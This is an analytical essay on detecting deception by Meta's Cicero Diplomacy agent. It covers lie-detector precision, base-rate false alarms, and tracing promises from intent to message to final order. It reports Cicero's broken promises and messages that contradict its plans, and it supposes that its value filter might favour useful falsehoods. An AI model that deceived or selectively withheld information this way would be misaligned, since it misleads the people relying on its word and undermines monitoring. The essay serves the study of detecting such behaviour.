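The paper doesn't test the classifier without the three board-based numbers, so we don't know how much Cicero's judgement contributed. The improvement from hand-corrected moves suggests that it helped, since those corrections change the numbers but not the message text.

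### Did anyone test the detector on Cicero's own messages?

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran a second test on a much larger collection from Meta, which they describe as 40,000 games and 13 million messages "from humans and CICERO players". But the collection matches in size the human games that Meta used to train Cicero, which contain 12.9 million messages. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the 2022 league, about 0.04% of that total, so even if the collection included them, a random sample would contain almost none. The paper reports no separate result for Cicero.

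This collection has no lie labels. The researchers ran the detectors, and human reviewers then checked flagged messages against the earlier conversation and the sender's final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727. Llama's alignment judgement flagged 6.6% with a precision of 0.282, and its direct judgement flagged 41.3%, too many for people to check.

The drop from 0.950 to 0.727 may not mean much. The paper doesn't give the number of messages checked, and 0.727 could come from as few as 11 flags, eight of them correct. The two tests also defined lies differently. In the first, a lie was a message that its sender had marked as one, but the reviewers in the second counted promises that didn't match the final orders, which includes honest changes of mind.

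CTRL-D caught one message that Llama missed, in which Russia offered to pull units back to Ukraine and Sevastopol if Austria left Serbia and moved a fleet to Smyrna. Llama caught another, in which Germany promised to move an army from Kiel to Munich and reassured its neighbour that they could share the victory. CTRL-D missed that message because the parser had misread the moves.

The Edge would be less useful for telling Cicero's lies from its honest suggestions. Cicero suggests the moves that suit it best, so its honest suggestions would tend to have a high Edge too.

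On the other hand, Cicero chooses its own moves with the same value function the detector uses, so the detector should predict Cicero's temptation to break a promise better than a person's. That could warn England about promises Cicero is likely to break. But the temptation may come from Russia's offer of support in a private conversation that England can't read.

### Why rare lies lead to false alarms

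The precision of 0.950 also depends on the share of test messages that were lies. Lies made up 8% of the 1,000 messages, compared with 4.9% in the full set of 12 games. They are probably much rarer among Cicero's messages. The expert labels from the 2024 games suggest a rate of about 0.4%, assuming the sample came from the four games it appears to.

Suppose that CTRL-D worked equally well on Cicero, catching 23.8% of the lies and wrongly flagging one truthful message in 920, as it did in the first test. For 10,000 messages, the results would be:

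| | 8% lies, as in the test | 0.4% lies, as estimated for Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 800 | 40 |
| Lies caught | 190 | 9.5 |
| Truthful messages | 9,200 | 9,960 |
| Truthful messages flagged | 10 | 10.8 |
| Precision | 190 / 200 = 0.95 | 9.5 / 20.3 = 0.47 |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but Cicero's messages contain one-twentieth as many lies for it to catch. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the messages are truthful either way. A flag that was right 19 times out of 20 for people would be right less than half the time for Cicero.

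Even that is uncertain, because the false-alarm rate comes from a single wrongly flagged message. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, which would mean about 60 false alarms and a precision of 0.14.

### Comparing Cicero's messages with its plans

Llama's alignment judgement used predicted orders because nobody can look up a human sender's plans. Researchers could use Cicero's actual intents instead, because Meta has released Cicero's code, and Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded 2,632 of the intents in the 24 games they ran in 2024.

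The researchers used Cicero's recorded intents, the plans it made before players talked each turn, only to measure persuasion. As they stand, these records would not be a good way to detect lies. Cicero sent 20,270 messages in those games, nearly eight for every recorded intent, so most messages have no recorded intent of their own.

An honest message can also look false when compared with an earlier plan. Suppose Cicero, playing Germany, starts the turn planning to enter the North Sea, but England persuades it to go to Sweden instead. Its reply "agreed, Sweden" is sincere even though it contradicts the initial intent.

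Bakhtin and colleagues made the closest published comparison of messages with the plans behind them, which they used to calibrate their correspondence filter, but they don't report what Cicero ordered at the end of those turns. Neither they nor Wongkamjan and colleagues report tracing Cicero's promises in the league or the 2024 games from intent to message to final order.

Such a study would need all three records for each promise, because they can agree or disagree in five ways. The table illustrates these with Germany's promise to England that the German fleet will go to Sweden.

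| Message | Intent at sending | Final order | What happened | Result if we check only the final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Sweden | Sweden | An honest promise, kept | Kept |
| Sweden | Norway | Norway | A lie if the sender meant to mislead, otherwise an error | Broken |
| Sweden | Sweden | Norway | A change of mind | Broken |
| Sweden | Norway | Sweden | A lie or an error that came true by the end of the turn | Kept |
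| Sweden | Norway | Denmark | A lie or an error, followed by a change of mind | Broken |

A program that compares only the message with the final order can't distinguish the second and third cases, because in both Germany promised Sweden and attacked Norway. Only the intent differs. The program also misses a false promise that happens to come true, which England would have no reason to complain about.

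When a player's intent is missing, the player's own label for a message can sometimes substitute for it. In one of the 2024 games, a human playing England told Germany "Yeah I am holding London" and marked the message as true, but then moved the army to Edinburgh. If the label is accurate, this was a change of mind. The broken-commitment program counted it the same way it would count a planned betrayal.

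The published estimates aren't enough to determine how many of Cicero's broken promises were errors and how many were changes of mind. The developers' calibration data suggest that about 0.9% of its messages contradicted its plan even after filtering, which would be about 60 of the 6,960 messages it sent to people in the 2024 games. It broke an estimated 38 promises to people in those games. Some of the contradictory messages may not be broken promises, because they deny an attack or concern the recipient's moves. But there were probably enough of them that errors could explain anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the broken promises.

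### Telling a lie from an error

If Cicero's message contradicts its intent, we still have to decide whether to call it a lie. Without a label from the sender, the natural first explanation is that the dialogue model made an error.

There is also a delay between Cicero's machines, so a log would have to include both the plan behind a message and the latest plan for the orders.

Researchers could also test whether Cicero's errors helped it more than chance would explain. Its value filter removes drafts that are bad for its expected score, so it might let through more false messages that help Cicero than false messages that hurt it. If the false messages Cicero sent had a clearly higher Edge than the false drafts it discarded, the software as a whole would be selecting useful falsehoods, even though no part of it was designed to lie. I doubt the effect would be large, since the filter usually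 removes nothing.

Matching messages to intents automatically is difficult too. The measure used in the developers' correspondence filter ranked a mismatched message as more suspicious than an ordinary one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A study of Cicero's lies would need people to read at least the messages that such a measure flagged.

### What the intents leave out

Cicero's intents contain only moves, so they can't show whether its offers of alliance or its claims of trust, gratitude or anger were sincere.

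Bakhtin and colleagues considered richer intents during development, including the actions of third players and the tone of the message. They rejected these because richer intents are harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planning module to choose, and more likely to give the dialogue model inputs unlike its training data.

Claims about third players are easier to check than claims about feelings, because the planning module assigns probabilities to the moves of every other player. If Cicero warned England that Russia was about to attack while giving that attack a probability of 2%, the warning wouldn't reflect Cicero's own prediction. Detecting this would require a separate record of the predictions, because they aren't part of the intent.

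Omissions are a harder problem because there is no false sentence to find. If Cicero plans to take Norway and writes to England only about the English Channel, researchers can see from the log that it left out the attack. But every message leaves out most of the sender's orders, so flagging every omission would be useless. Researchers would have to know which omissions mattered, in the sense that England would have moved differently if it had been told.

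Cicero's value filter already estimates something similar. A log of the discarded drafts would sometimes include an honest message Cicero had written about the attack but not sent. This wouldn't prove that Cicero withheld the information for strategic reasons, because it picks at random from the drafts that pass the filter and may have picked another.
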